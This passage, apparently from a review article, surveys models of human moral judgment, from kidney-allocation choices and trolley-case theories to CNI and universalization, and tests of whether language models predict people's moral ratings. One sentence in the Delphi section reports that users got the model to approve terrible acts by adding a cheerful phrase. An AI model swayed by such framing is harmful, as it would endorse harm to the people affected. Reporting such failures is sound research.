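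For the first pair, the interviewers picked two features that the participant had called relevant and set them against each other, keeping everything else equal. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, where many people had changed their answers to them. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently and worked out the common themes with their colleagues.

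Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature instead of counting it proportionally. Some treated waiting time as important only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so a different briefing might have produced a different threshold.

Participants also simplified the choice by ignoring features they thought irrelevant, such as working hours, and relevant features on which the two patients were nearly equal. When the choice remained difficult, eight participants based their decision on a single feature, but they did not all use the same one. On one of the shared pairs, one person chose the patient who would live longer, while another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer.

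The weight participants gave some features depended on context. Two participants cared about a patient's children only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that the children probably were too. Another participant gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in the other, because the patients in the first pair were more alike in other respects.

These habits cause different problems for a weighted sum. A threshold on one feature breaks linearity, but an additive model with a suitable curve can represent it. Caring about children only when they are young breaks additivity. Dropping small differences is worse still, because it may be impossible to give each patient a score at all. One participant put life-years first and looked at dependents only when the life-years were close. Suppose that "close" means within five years (the interview gave no number),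 and take three patients:

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

This participant would choose A over B and B over C, because the life-years in each pair are close and the participant decides by dependents. But they would choose C over A, because a six-year difference is too large to ignore. A model that gives each patient a single score will get at least one of these choices wrong, whatever the scores are.

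Some of the interview evidence supports weighted sums. Four participants gave the patients points. One of them counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and life-years mattered more, which is effectively a weighted sum. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that assigning weights to features came closest to their own. They could say which features weighed more, but not by how much.

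Each participant made only three choices in the interviews, which is far too few to fit a model, so nobody can tell whether the rules that participants described would predict their choices better than weights would. Two of the three pairs were also unusually difficult, and people may use special rules for difficult choices. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have left out considerations that influenced them. Four of the 20 changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One of them had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of the quality of life after a transplant.

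### Letting each person simplify the features

Cousins and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the interviews, built their threshold model around this kind of simplification. The model first adjusts each feature with a curve, then adds up the results. It learns the curves separately for each person, and each curve may only rise or only fall. It can also choose one feature, such as dependents, and learn a different set of curves for each of that feature's values, as it did for the participant who counted life-years only when a patient had no dependents.

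They compared it with ten other models on data from 55 people and five simulated decision-makers. The people came from the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and each had given several hundred answers. The simulated decision-makers followed rules from the interviews. The table gives the average accuracy of four of the models on held-out answers.

| Model | 15 people, first study | 40 people, second study | Simulated decision-makers |
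|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than the weighted sum. The neural network did slightly worse than both, as the car dilemmas would suggest, because a few hundred answers are too few to train it well. Participants in these studies sometimes changed their answers to disputed pairs, so an accuracy of 0.90 on a random mixture may leave little room for improvement.

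The advantage was larger for the five simulated decision-makers, whose thresholds were strict by design. The two-stage model beat both the weighted sum and the neural network on four of them. It did not beat both on the fifth, which counts how many features favour each patient. This makes sense because that rule depends only on which patient is ahead on each feature, and separate scores for the two patients generally cannot express that.

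Cousins and colleagues accept that people sometimes break their model's assumptions, for instance by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. They suggest that the assumptions describe the process people would like to follow, but they leave open whether a model should copy that process or the one people actually use.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Long before anyone modelled choices about who should get a kidney, the psychologist Paul Hoffman argued in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) that a weighted sum can reproduce a clinician's judgments without describing how the clinician reaches them. He borrowed the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

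Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) presents evidence that weighted sums predict outcomes well even when nobody has fitted the weights, for example when every feature gets a weight of the same size and the correct sign. If the exact weights matter so little, a good prediction is weak evidence that a person uses those weights, or any weights.

Dawes's point fits the earlier study of car dilemmas less well. A model that gave all 20 kinds of character the same value had an accuracy of only 0.571, compared with 0.732 when each kind had its own value. Equal values can't separate two sides with the same number of characters, as many of the dilemmas had. His point fits choices between patients better, because people mostly agree on whether a feature counts for or against a patient.

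A weighted sum can predict most of a person's choices even when the person follows a different rule. Suppose patients have zero, one or two dependents and would gain one, two or three decades of life. A person chooses a patient with dependents over one without, and otherwise chooses whoever would gain more decades. The nine possible patients make 36 pairs, and this rule decides 33 of them. A weighted sum that gives 2.5 points per dependent and 1 point per decade predicts the person's choice in 30 of the 33, or 91 per cent, and no other weights do better. It fails only when one patient has two dependents and the other has one dependent but more decades to gain. With more features, such pairs could easily be a smaller share of the total, and the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers would make the failures harder to detect.

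The wrong rule leads to bad predictions when the model is applied to patients unlike those in the survey. Suppose one patient has five dependents and would gain 10 years, while another has one dependent and would gain 30. The person in the example would choose the second patient without hesitation, but under the weighted sum, that patient would have to gain 110 years to score as high as the first.

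## Do models of intention, causation and rules explain what weighted features miss?

Switching the trolley and pushing a man off the footbridge both sacrifice one person to save five, but people who saw either case first in the boxcar experiment on average rated the switch as good and the push as bad. A weighted sum that counts only the people on each track can't reproduce this difference.

Adding a feature for pushing, with a negative weight, would not explain why people also rated the trapdoor version as bad on average, since nobody pushes anyone in it. That version would need its own feature, and a model extended this way can explain each new case only after people have judged it. Several groups have therefore tried to model how people judge a story by working out what causes what, what the agent was trying to do and which rules apply.

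### A grammar of acts

The political philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that our sense of right and wrong might resemble our sense of grammar. Native English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to state the rule it breaks, and linguists reconstruct the rules from these reactions. *Reviving Rawls Linguistic Analogy* traces the logic of this comparison to the linguist Noam Chomsky. It asks whether people are aware of their moral grammar when they judge, and whether a universal grammar allows each child to build a particular one.

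The legal scholar John Mikhail set out a research programme based on this idea in *Universal moral grammar* (2007). His model takes a short story as input and outputs a verdict on whether the act was permissible. To reach the verdict, the listener turns the story into an act tree, which shows which acts the agent performs by performing others. In the switch case, the trunk of the tree runs from throwing the switch to turning the trolley to saving the five. The collision with the one worker is a side branch, because saving the five doesn't depend on it. In the footbridge case, the collision is part of the trunk because it stops the trolley.

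The listener then applies rules to the tree. One rule forbids battery, which means striking or touching people without their consent. Another, a version of the doctrine of double effect, permits an otherwise forbidden act if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs the bad and no better option is available. This second rule permits the switch but not the push.

It matters that the rule mentions battery as well as killing. The five are saved only if the trolley hits the man from the footbridge, but he doesn't have to die. His death is therefore a side effect even here, so a rule that forbade only killing as a means would allow the push.

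The loop case is a harder test of the rules. The side track curves back to the main line, so a diverted trolley will still reach the five unless the body of a man on the loop stops it. The collision is again part of the trunk, so the rules forbid throwing the switch. In the 42-country study, support for the sacrifice was somewhat lower in a case like this than in the ordinary switch case, as the theory predicts, but most people still accepted the sacrifice, even though the rules forbid it.

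Support fell much further, to about half, on the footbridge, although the collision plays the same part in the plan there as on the loop. Pushing someone is itself a battery, so a grammar that counted batteries could explain the second drop, but only if it returned degrees of wrongness instead of a yes or no. The rules were meant to explain cases like these, so getting their order right is weaker evidence than predicting an unfamiliar case would be.

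Someone also has to draw the tree for the model, and it isn't always clear from a story how to draw it. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), someone raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. Raising the hand to hit the person is much worse than raising it to answer a question. The movement and the injury are the same in both cases, so the listener has to infer which effect belongs on the trunk.

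Philosophers disagree about how much the comparison with language explains. Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, applies Mikhail's findings to the ethics of W. D. Ross, who held that moral theory should reflect the convictions of mature people, and concludes that the findings at least partly support Ross. Martin, in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, considers the idea of a shared moral grammar deeply flawed. One reason for doubt is that people divide quite evenly on the footbridge case, while speakers of a language rarely do so on whether an ordinary sentence is grammatical.

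### Inferring what the agent intended

A later model calculates intentions instead of relying on a hand-drawn tree. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, start from a diagram of the agent's possible choices, the events they cause and the value of each outcome to the agent. They assume that the agent follows the plan with the highest expected value. The agent intends an effect if removing that effect from the diagram would change the plan:

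agent intends X if (best plan without X) ≠ (best plan with X)

If the plan would change only when several effects are removed together, the agent intends the smallest set of effects whose removal would change it. The definition adapts a counterfactual account of causation, in which, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

At the ordinary switch, saving the five is worth 5 to the agent, killing the man on the side track is worth −1, and throwing the switch has a small negative value. If the man were not there, the agent would still throw the switch, so hitting him is a side effect. If the five were not there, the agent would leave the switch alone, so saving them is intended. On the loop, throwing the switch would be useless without the collision, because the trolley would carry on round to the five, so the agent intends to hit the man. But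 the agent would still throw the switch if the collision didn't kill him, so it doesn't intend to kill him.

Because the calculation covers whole plans, it can also evaluate an act that looks terrible on its own. Suppose one person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley toward the five people. But if the person throwing it also plans to throw the second switch, the full plan kills nobody, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find the first step permissible.

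So far we have assumed that we know what the agent values. An observer who sees only the action has to infer those values from it using Bayes' rule, which specifies how much each piece of evidence should change a belief. The model starts with a population of possible agents. With the settings that fit the data best, 10 per cent of them want to kill as many people as possible. Each of the others has a 5 per cent chance, separately for each track, of wanting the people on it dead. Random error also affects how each agent values the two groups. The computer draws agents from this population, works out what each would do, and discards those who would not have acted as the real agent did.

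Before Hank, the man at the switch, does anything, there is a 14.5 per cent chance that he wants the people on the side track dead (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05). Suppose he diverts the trolley from five people onto one. Most well-meaning agents would do that too, and under these settings the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If he diverts it from one person onto five, it rises to about 49 per cent, because few well-meaning agents would. (These figures leave out the small cost of acting.)

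The same reasoning can leave an observer unsure why someone acted. If Hank saves two strangers and lets his brother die, he may believe that all lives count equally, or he may have wanted to kill his brother.

Let h be the probability that Hank intended harm, and d the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The model's prediction of how many people will find his action permissible is

permissibility = 0.8 × 1 / (1 + exp(−7(0.3 − h))) + 0.2 × 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3d))

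When Hank saves five people and one dies, d is 4. If h is 0.1, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.80. If he kills five to save one and h is 0.5, the prediction is about 0.20. Most of the difference comes from the inferred intention, and the death toll matters mainly as evidence of what Hank wanted.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on the tracks. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill or to save, and whether he believed that all lives should count equally. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. A version with three adjustable numbers instead of five reached 0.95.

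These correlations are impressive, but the researchers chose the settings to fit the same answers. Averaging over 100 people also removes most of the variation between individuals. More importantly, all 11 versions used the ordinary side track, so hitting the person there was never a means of saving the others. The experiment therefore tested the inferences about Hank's wishes but not the distinction between the switch and the loop. For the loop, the researchers only checked that the model matched the published finding that people judge it less permissible. They left the case with two switches for a later experiment. Because the agent intends a collision in both the loop and the footbridge, the definition also gives the same answer for both and doesn't explain why support drops between them.

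*How Likely Is it that I Would Act the Same Way* (2024) describes another model in which the observer has to fill in facts the story leaves out. The observer judges a person's behaviour by how likely the observer would be to do the same in that person's position. Suppose you would steal bread nine times in ten if your family were starving, and one time in twenty otherwise. If you think there is a 30 per cent chance that a thief's family is starving, the probability that you would have acted the same way is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.31. If you then learn that the family is starving, the probability rises to 0.9 and you judge the thief less harshly.

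This model predicted judgments under uncertainty better than theories based on social norms or on harm in four studies, where 601 participants judged invented stories or behaviour in economic games. It therefore has support from outside the trolley problem. But it takes the observer's own readiness to steal as given, so it does not explain why people would steal bread for their family but would not steal a television. That is the kind of thing a moral grammar is supposed to explain.

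### Splitting answers into tendencies

Other researchers use models to measure what lies behind the answers. Suppose Ana and Ben both reject half of the sacrifices that would save more people. They may still differ in why. Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced to moral psychology in 2013, also includes dilemmas where the harm would not bring about a greater good. It estimates a utilitarian tendency U and a deontological tendency D from two equations:

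P(reject harm that brings a greater good) = (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm that does not) = U + (1 − U) × D

U is the difference between the two rejection rates. If Ana rejects 90 per cent of the harms that serve no greater good, her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and her D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If Ben rejects only 60 per cent of them, his U is 0.1 and his D is 0.56. Ana is both more sensitive to consequences and more opposed to causing harm than Ben, and the two tendencies cancel out in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas.

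D may partly reflect a preference for not acting, which has little to do with norms. Suppose a man is about to fall from the footbridge in front of the trolley, which would save the five, and you could stop him by grabbing his arm. Someone who refuses to push the man in the original case and also refuses to grab his arm in this one may simply prefer not to act. *To kill or not to kill*, which reviews measures of this kind, describes this as a possible reluctance to insert oneself into events.

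The CNI model, which Gawronski and others published in 2017, separates these possibilities. C stands for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms and I for a general preference for inaction. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) gives an example in which the participant runs a hospital where a foreign student has a contagious virus. In one pair of versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student. In the other pair, taking her out of quarantine would save her but might spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

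The equations work like a sequence of chances. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the participant chooses inaction with probability I. Write r for the probability of acting by the last route, so r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The four probabilities of acting are then

- norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs: C + r
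- norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits: r
- norm requires the act, benefits exceed costs: C + (1 − C)N + r
- norm requires the act, costs exceed benefits: (1 − C)N + r

A computer searches for the values of C, N and I that make the participants' answers most probable. These three values have to account for four rates, so the model can fail to fit, but Gawronski and Ng report that it usually fits adequately.

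In one study, the estimates were C = 0.27, N = 0.36 and I = 0.59 for people low in psychopathic traits, and C = 0.13, N = 0.00 and I = 0.53 for people high in them. With these estimates, the equations give the following probabilities of acting, with the hospital versions as examples of each type.

| Action | Norm favours | Consequences favour | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
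| Give medicine, virus kills | Inaction | Action | 46% | 54% |
| Give medicine, virus causes cramps | Inaction | Inaction | 19% | 41% |
| End quarantine, virus causes cramps | Action | Action | 72% | 54% |
| End quarantine, virus kills | Action | Inaction | 45% | 41% |

In the first row, which has the same structure as the trolley problem, people high in psychopathy look more utilitarian. Their probability of accepting the sacrifice is 0.13 + 0.87 × 1 × 0.47, or 0.54, compared with 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.64 × 0.41, or 0.46, for the low group. Yet the high group was less sensitive to consequences. It accepted more sacrifices because the norm against harm had no measurable effect on its answers. This could explain the puzzling link between "utilitarian" answers and psychopathic traits.

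The model also helps explain why people answer differently when asked what is acceptable and what they would do. In another study, asking participants what they would do, rather than what was acceptable, lowered N from 0.32 to 0.23 and raised I from 0.44 to 0.58, with almost no change in C. Process dissociation could miss these changes because N and I both contribute to D and moved in opposite directions.

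C and N are fairly stable traits, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 between measurements a month apart, compared with 0.41 for I. In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020), researchers estimated each person's three numbers from half of the dilemmas and used them to predict that person's ordinary sacrificial choices in the other half. The numbers explained 16 to 27 per cent of the differences between people. This tests the numbers on new questions, though of the same types and from the same set.

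However, the CNI model can't distinguish between the switch and footbridge cases that began this section. In both, a norm forbids killing and acting does more good than harm, so both belong in the first row and get the same probability. The researcher must also decide beforehand which norm applies to each dilemma and which outcome is better.

### What do the "perverse" answers mean?

Critics have objected most strongly to this last point. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) call answers "perverse" when they go against both the norm and the consequences, such as giving a deadly medicine to prevent stomach cramps. In the model's equations, the probabilities of the two perverse answers, wrongly acting in the second row and wrongly refusing to act in the third, add up to (1 − C)(1 − N), which is the probability that the answer depends on I. If nobody gave perverse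 answers, there would be no way to estimate I.

The table implies many of them. Even people low in psychopathy act 19 per cent of the time when both considerations oppose acting, and refuse 28 per cent of the time when both favour it. Baron and Goodwin suspect that many participants disagree with the researchers about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. When they asked people about some of the dilemmas, the answers often differed from the intended classification. In a follow-up, Baron and Goodwin (2021) add that psychopathy may affect how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas rather than how much they care about norms or consequences.

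Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model describes how answers vary, not the thoughts behind them. N measures whether people act more often when an act prevents immediate harm than when it causes immediate harm, whatever norm they have in mind. They did find that norms lacked the expected effect in one of the six original scenarios, about a kidnapping, and recommended dropping it. They also object to the word "perverse", arguing that a reluctance to act is a real tendency that researchers should measure.

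If we accept this reply, the model still describes people's answers but explains them less well. Suppose someone always follows what they take to be the relevant norm and ignores consequences, but reads a third of the dilemmas in the opposite way from the researchers. They will refuse to act two-thirds of the time when the researchers think a norm forbids the act, and one-third of the time when the researchers think a norm requires it. The equations give C = 0, N = 0.33 and I = 0.5. From those values, a researcher would conclude that the person follows norms a third of the time and otherwise chooses at random, when in fact the person follows a norm every time. A low N in people high in psychopathy could mean that they care less about norms, but the answers alone can't rule out that they read the dilemmas differently.

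Baron and Goodwin also objected that it is arbitrary to put consequences before norms in the sequence, and that reversing the order can reverse findings. Gawronski and colleagues accept that the order is arbitrary. They point out that the reversals came from a process dissociation model, and that putting norms before consequences in the CNI model left every difference between groups in the same direction. Statistical significance changed in 3 of 24 comparisons. In one study, for example, women's greater sensitivity to consequences became significant only under the new order. This answers the objection about reversed findings, but the size of an effect still depends partly on the order chosen, which the data can't settle.

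Another problem is that the model uses a single N for norms that forbid acts and norms that require them. One team tested this by letting participants skip dilemmas and found, unexpectedly, that norms requiring action had a stronger effect than norms forbidding it. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the results, since norms and consequences conflicted in 74 per cent of the skipped dilemmas. It is unclear whether the same problem affects the original version.

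### What if everybody did that?

Some acts seem wrong even though they harm nobody, intend no harm and break no established rule. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) formalises the question "What if everybody did that?" in a computational model. Suppose a new kind of net catches more fish, and a lake can support five people using it but would be empty within a year if ten did. If only three people want to use the net, they can all do so safely, but if 20 want to and all of them did, the fish would not survive.

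One person's use of the net has the same effect on the lake in both situations as long as the others hold back. A model of actual outcomes therefore gives the same verdict in both, as does a model of intention. Universalization evaluates what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the net did so, which makes using it acceptable in the first situation and wrong in the second. The verdict depends on how many people are interested, even if none of them acts. Levine and colleagues report that both adults and children judge this way. The weakness is that the verdict also depends on how one describes the act. "Using the new net" would empty the lake if everyone did it, but "using the new net when fewer than five others do" would not.

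Universalization is one way of finding out what people could agree to. Contractualism is the philosophical view that right actions are those allowed by rules that everyone could reasonably accept. Levine and others base a more recent psychological theory, resource-rational contractualism, on this view. According to this theory, people would ideally judge an act by whether everyone affected would agree to it, but working that out is slow, so they often use a simpler method, such as a fixed rule or a quick comparison of outcomes.

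A clinic queue shows how this might work. The rule "wait your turn" usually gives the result that everyone in the queue would agree to, and following it takes no thought. When a man having an asthma attack asks to go first, the rule gives the wrong result, and it is easy to see that the others would let him through. Suppose the rule matches the ideal agreement 90 per cent of the time and careful thought matches it 99 per cent of the time, but the extra effort of thinking is as bad as 18 units of harm. Thinking lowers the chance of a mistake by 9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake would do more than 200 units of harm (18 ÷ 0.09). People should therefore follow the rule in ordinary queues and reconsider it when somebody's life is at risk.

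The theory could explain why the same person appeals to rules in one case and to consequences in another. But it is flexible enough to fit either result, because a researcher can say afterwards that thinking took too much effort when people followed a rule and was worth the effort when they broke it. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, the researcher has to measure or control the effort of thinking before seeing the answers.

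*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), one of the commentaries on the theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that the different ways of deciding may be less hierarchical than the theory proposes. Habits learned from past rewards persist and influence people's judgments, which suggests that mental capacity alone doesn't determine how people decide.

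The CNI studies provide some indirect evidence on this dispute. If busy people fell back on rules, giving them a second mental task should raise N, the measure of sensitivity to norms. In two experiments, N stayed at 0.25 in one and went from 0.28 to 0.27 in the other, while the preference for inaction rose from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.46 to 0.55. People who score higher on tests of reflective thinking also tend to have a higher N, so sensitivity to norms doesn't seem to be just a shortcut people use when they aren't thinking. A defender of the theory could answer that doing nothing is itself the rule that takes the least effort, or that N measures something other than the rules the theory is about.

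### Values, response times and culture

All of this may be more machinery than moral judgment needs. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe a simple model of choices with real consequences, in which people can earn extra money, m, by giving extra electric shocks, s, to themselves or a stranger:

value of the harmful option = (1 − κ) × m − κ × s

The logistic rule turns this value into a probability, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly the person dislikes causing the pain. With κ = 0.6, the person would require more than 15 extra units of money to inflict ten extra shocks. The same two quantities also help predict blame, which rises with the pain someone inflicts and falls with the profit. This model is a weighted sum, with no act tree or inference about intention, but the experiment doesn't vary the causal structure.

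*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* makes the bolder claim that a special moral system, such as Mikhail's grammar, is unnecessary if a general process of choosing the more valuable option can explain the data. American students first valued people such as a nun, a soldier or a convict, and groups of such people, relative to a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. Students in Britain and China then decided whether to save one person or group if that would kill another. The first British experiment compared only individuals, while the second British experiment and the Chinese one compared options of 1 to 53 people, such as 3 nuns and 47 soldiers.

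The model treats each decision as a random walk. Small pieces of evidence about which option is worth more move the walk toward one option or the other until it reaches a boundary, which determines the choice. If the two values are close, the walk takes longer and is more likely to end at the less valuable option. The model therefore predicts response times as well as choices.

The starting point of the walk can also favour one answer. Suppose each boundary is five steps from the middle and each step has a 55 per cent chance of going towards acting. A walk that starts in the middle ends in action 73 per cent of the time. A walk that starts three steps closer to doing nothing ends in action only 38 per cent of the time, although the evidence is the same.

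In three experiments, the model explained 88 to 93 per cent of the variation in average choices and response times, and 82 to 89 per cent in data held back from fitting. After exclusions, two of the experiments had 32 and 58 British participants, and the third had 39 Chinese participants. The Chinese participants were much more reluctant to act, which the model represented by moving the starting point 57 per cent of the way towards doing nothing. Without this shift, it explained only 32 per cent of the variation in their answers.

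Predicting one population's choices from values collected in another is a stronger test than most models in this section have had. But the researchers fitted the starting point and several other numbers to each new group. They also averaged the answers by how much the American values overlapped, so the results are little evidence of how well the model predicts an individual's choices. And the list of people ranged from rapists and terrorists to police officers and orphans, and most societies would probably rank them in a similar order.

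Every dilemma in these experiments also had the same form, in which saving one person or group caused another to die. The switch and footbridge cases can involve the same people, so the values and the evidence would be the same for both. The model could then produce different verdicts only by using a different starting point for each case, and the theory doesn't determine in advance how far the footbridge should shift the starting point.

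## Can language models predict human moral judgments?

For every model described so far, a researcher must first list the patients' features, draw the act tree or decide which norm applies. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes the story itself as input, so it can return a verdict on the switch case, the footbridge case or a story that nobody has judged before. Since 2023, psychologists have argued about how well these verdicts match people's.

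### How text becomes a prediction

A language model is a neural network that its developers have trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zi / T) / Σ exp(zj / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens. T is the temperature, which the user can set. With two candidate tokens and T = 1, this is the logistic choice rule again, except that the scores come from billions of adjustable numbers instead of a few weights. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further on human ratings of its output, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text.

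Suppose a researcher asks a language model how ethical it is to read a friend's diary, on a scale from −4 to 4. If "−2" has a score of 2, "−3" has a score of 0 and every other answer has a negligible probability, the model answers −2 about 88 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at T = 0.5. The researcher can treat this rating as a prediction of the average person's rating, often after including a few rated examples in the question to show how the scale works. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on recorded human judgments so that those judgments become more probable. Or they can ask the model directly what share of people would choose each answer, which may lead to a different prediction than asking for a rating.

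### ETHICS and Delphi

Early work relied on fine-tuning. ETHICS, a 2020 dataset, contains short scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and common-sense morality, each with a label to predict. Researchers fine-tuned language models on some of the scenarios and tested them on the rest, with only partial success at first. The dataset's compilers aimed for scenarios on which people largely agree, so a high score shows that a model can tell clear wrongs from acceptable acts, but not that it would predict how people split over the footbridge dilemma.

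Many later tests had a similar design. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the field mostly checks whether language models match human judgments on curated scenarios. People who write such scenarios usually leave out irrelevant facts, which makes the scenarios easier to judge than real situations.

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI opened Delphi to the public, a language model fine-tuned on a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgments about everyday situations. Visitors soon found that adding a cheerful phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it approve of a terrible act it had condemned. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi substantially outperformed general-purpose language models such as GPT-4 and adjusted to subtle changes of context,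 but inherited biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Delphi's developers recommended combining language models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly.

In both projects, the test scenarios resembled those used for training because they came from the same collections. ETHICS has also been on the internet for years, so newer language models may have been trained on its questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. It can make a model look better at predicting judgments than it is, because the model may be repeating answers from its training data.

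### A correlation of 0.95

Much of the later debate concerns general-purpose language models, which were not trained specifically to predict moral judgments. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with people on 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, and the correlation was similar across ages and genders. Dillion and colleagues suggested that language models might sometimes replace human participants, for instance when researchers try out new scenarios.

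Other psychologists had already published these scenarios, so GPT-3.5's training data could have been contaminated with the scenarios' wording and possibly the average ratings. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not released that data.

### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues altered 30 of the scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. After exclusions, 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The table compares some of their average ratings with those of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of a later OpenAI model.

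| Original → altered scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
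| Rescuing a kitten from a tree → a tree from a kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon on the proper course as slightly worse than cheating. Across all 30 pairs of original and altered scenarios, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The two models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 and 0.53 on the altered ones.

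Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text that looks similar rather than text with a similar meaning. The instructions warned that surprising words were not errors and should be taken at face value, which counts against the objection that GPT-4o-mini treated the odd sentences as misprints of familiar ones. Training-data contamination would also produce these results, since the original sentences were already in print and the altered versions were new.

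The same thing seems to happen in medical ethics. SciTechDaily's *This One Twist Was Enough to Fool ChatGPT* describes a study in which researchers changed a well-known case about parents who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the new version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many language models still recommended overriding their refusal.

Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical argument against replacing participants with language models. Van Rooij and colleagues proved, roughly, that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as people do to every possible input. If so, every language model must fail somewhere. But the proof doesn't show where, and a model that failed only on bizarre questions would still be useful for ordinary ones. Another objection is that researchers would have to check the predictions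 against human answers anyway, so they could use those answers instead. This objection is convincing for a single small experiment, but less so if 200 human answers can validate a model that then makes predictions for 20,000 scenarios.

### Correlation is not accuracy

Suppose people's average ratings of three acts are −2, 0 and 2, and a language model predicts −3.5, 0 and 3.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the predictions rise in exact proportion to the ratings. But the model misses by 1.5 points at both ends. The squared error, averaged over the acts, shows what the correlation leaves out:

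mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of standard deviations) × (1 − correlation)

In the example, both means are 0 and the last term is zero. The standard deviations are 1.63 and 2.86, so the whole error of 1.5 comes from the predictions being too spread out. Correlation affects only the last term.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a study in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared how two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, and 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Contamination is unlikely to explain these gaps,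 because exposure to people's ratings should have brought the models' predictions closer to them.

One language model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings had 57 different values. Ohio State University points out that the models therefore gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. However, some of this difference may arise because an average can take almost any value, whereas a respondent who answers in whole numbers from −4 to 4 has only nine to choose from.

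Exaggeration is fairly easy to correct. Multiplying the predictions in the example by 4/7 makes them all exact, and a researcher needs human ratings of only a few acts to find that factor. Rescaling would not fix the marathon predictions, because GPT-4o-mini ranked the honest runner below the cheat.

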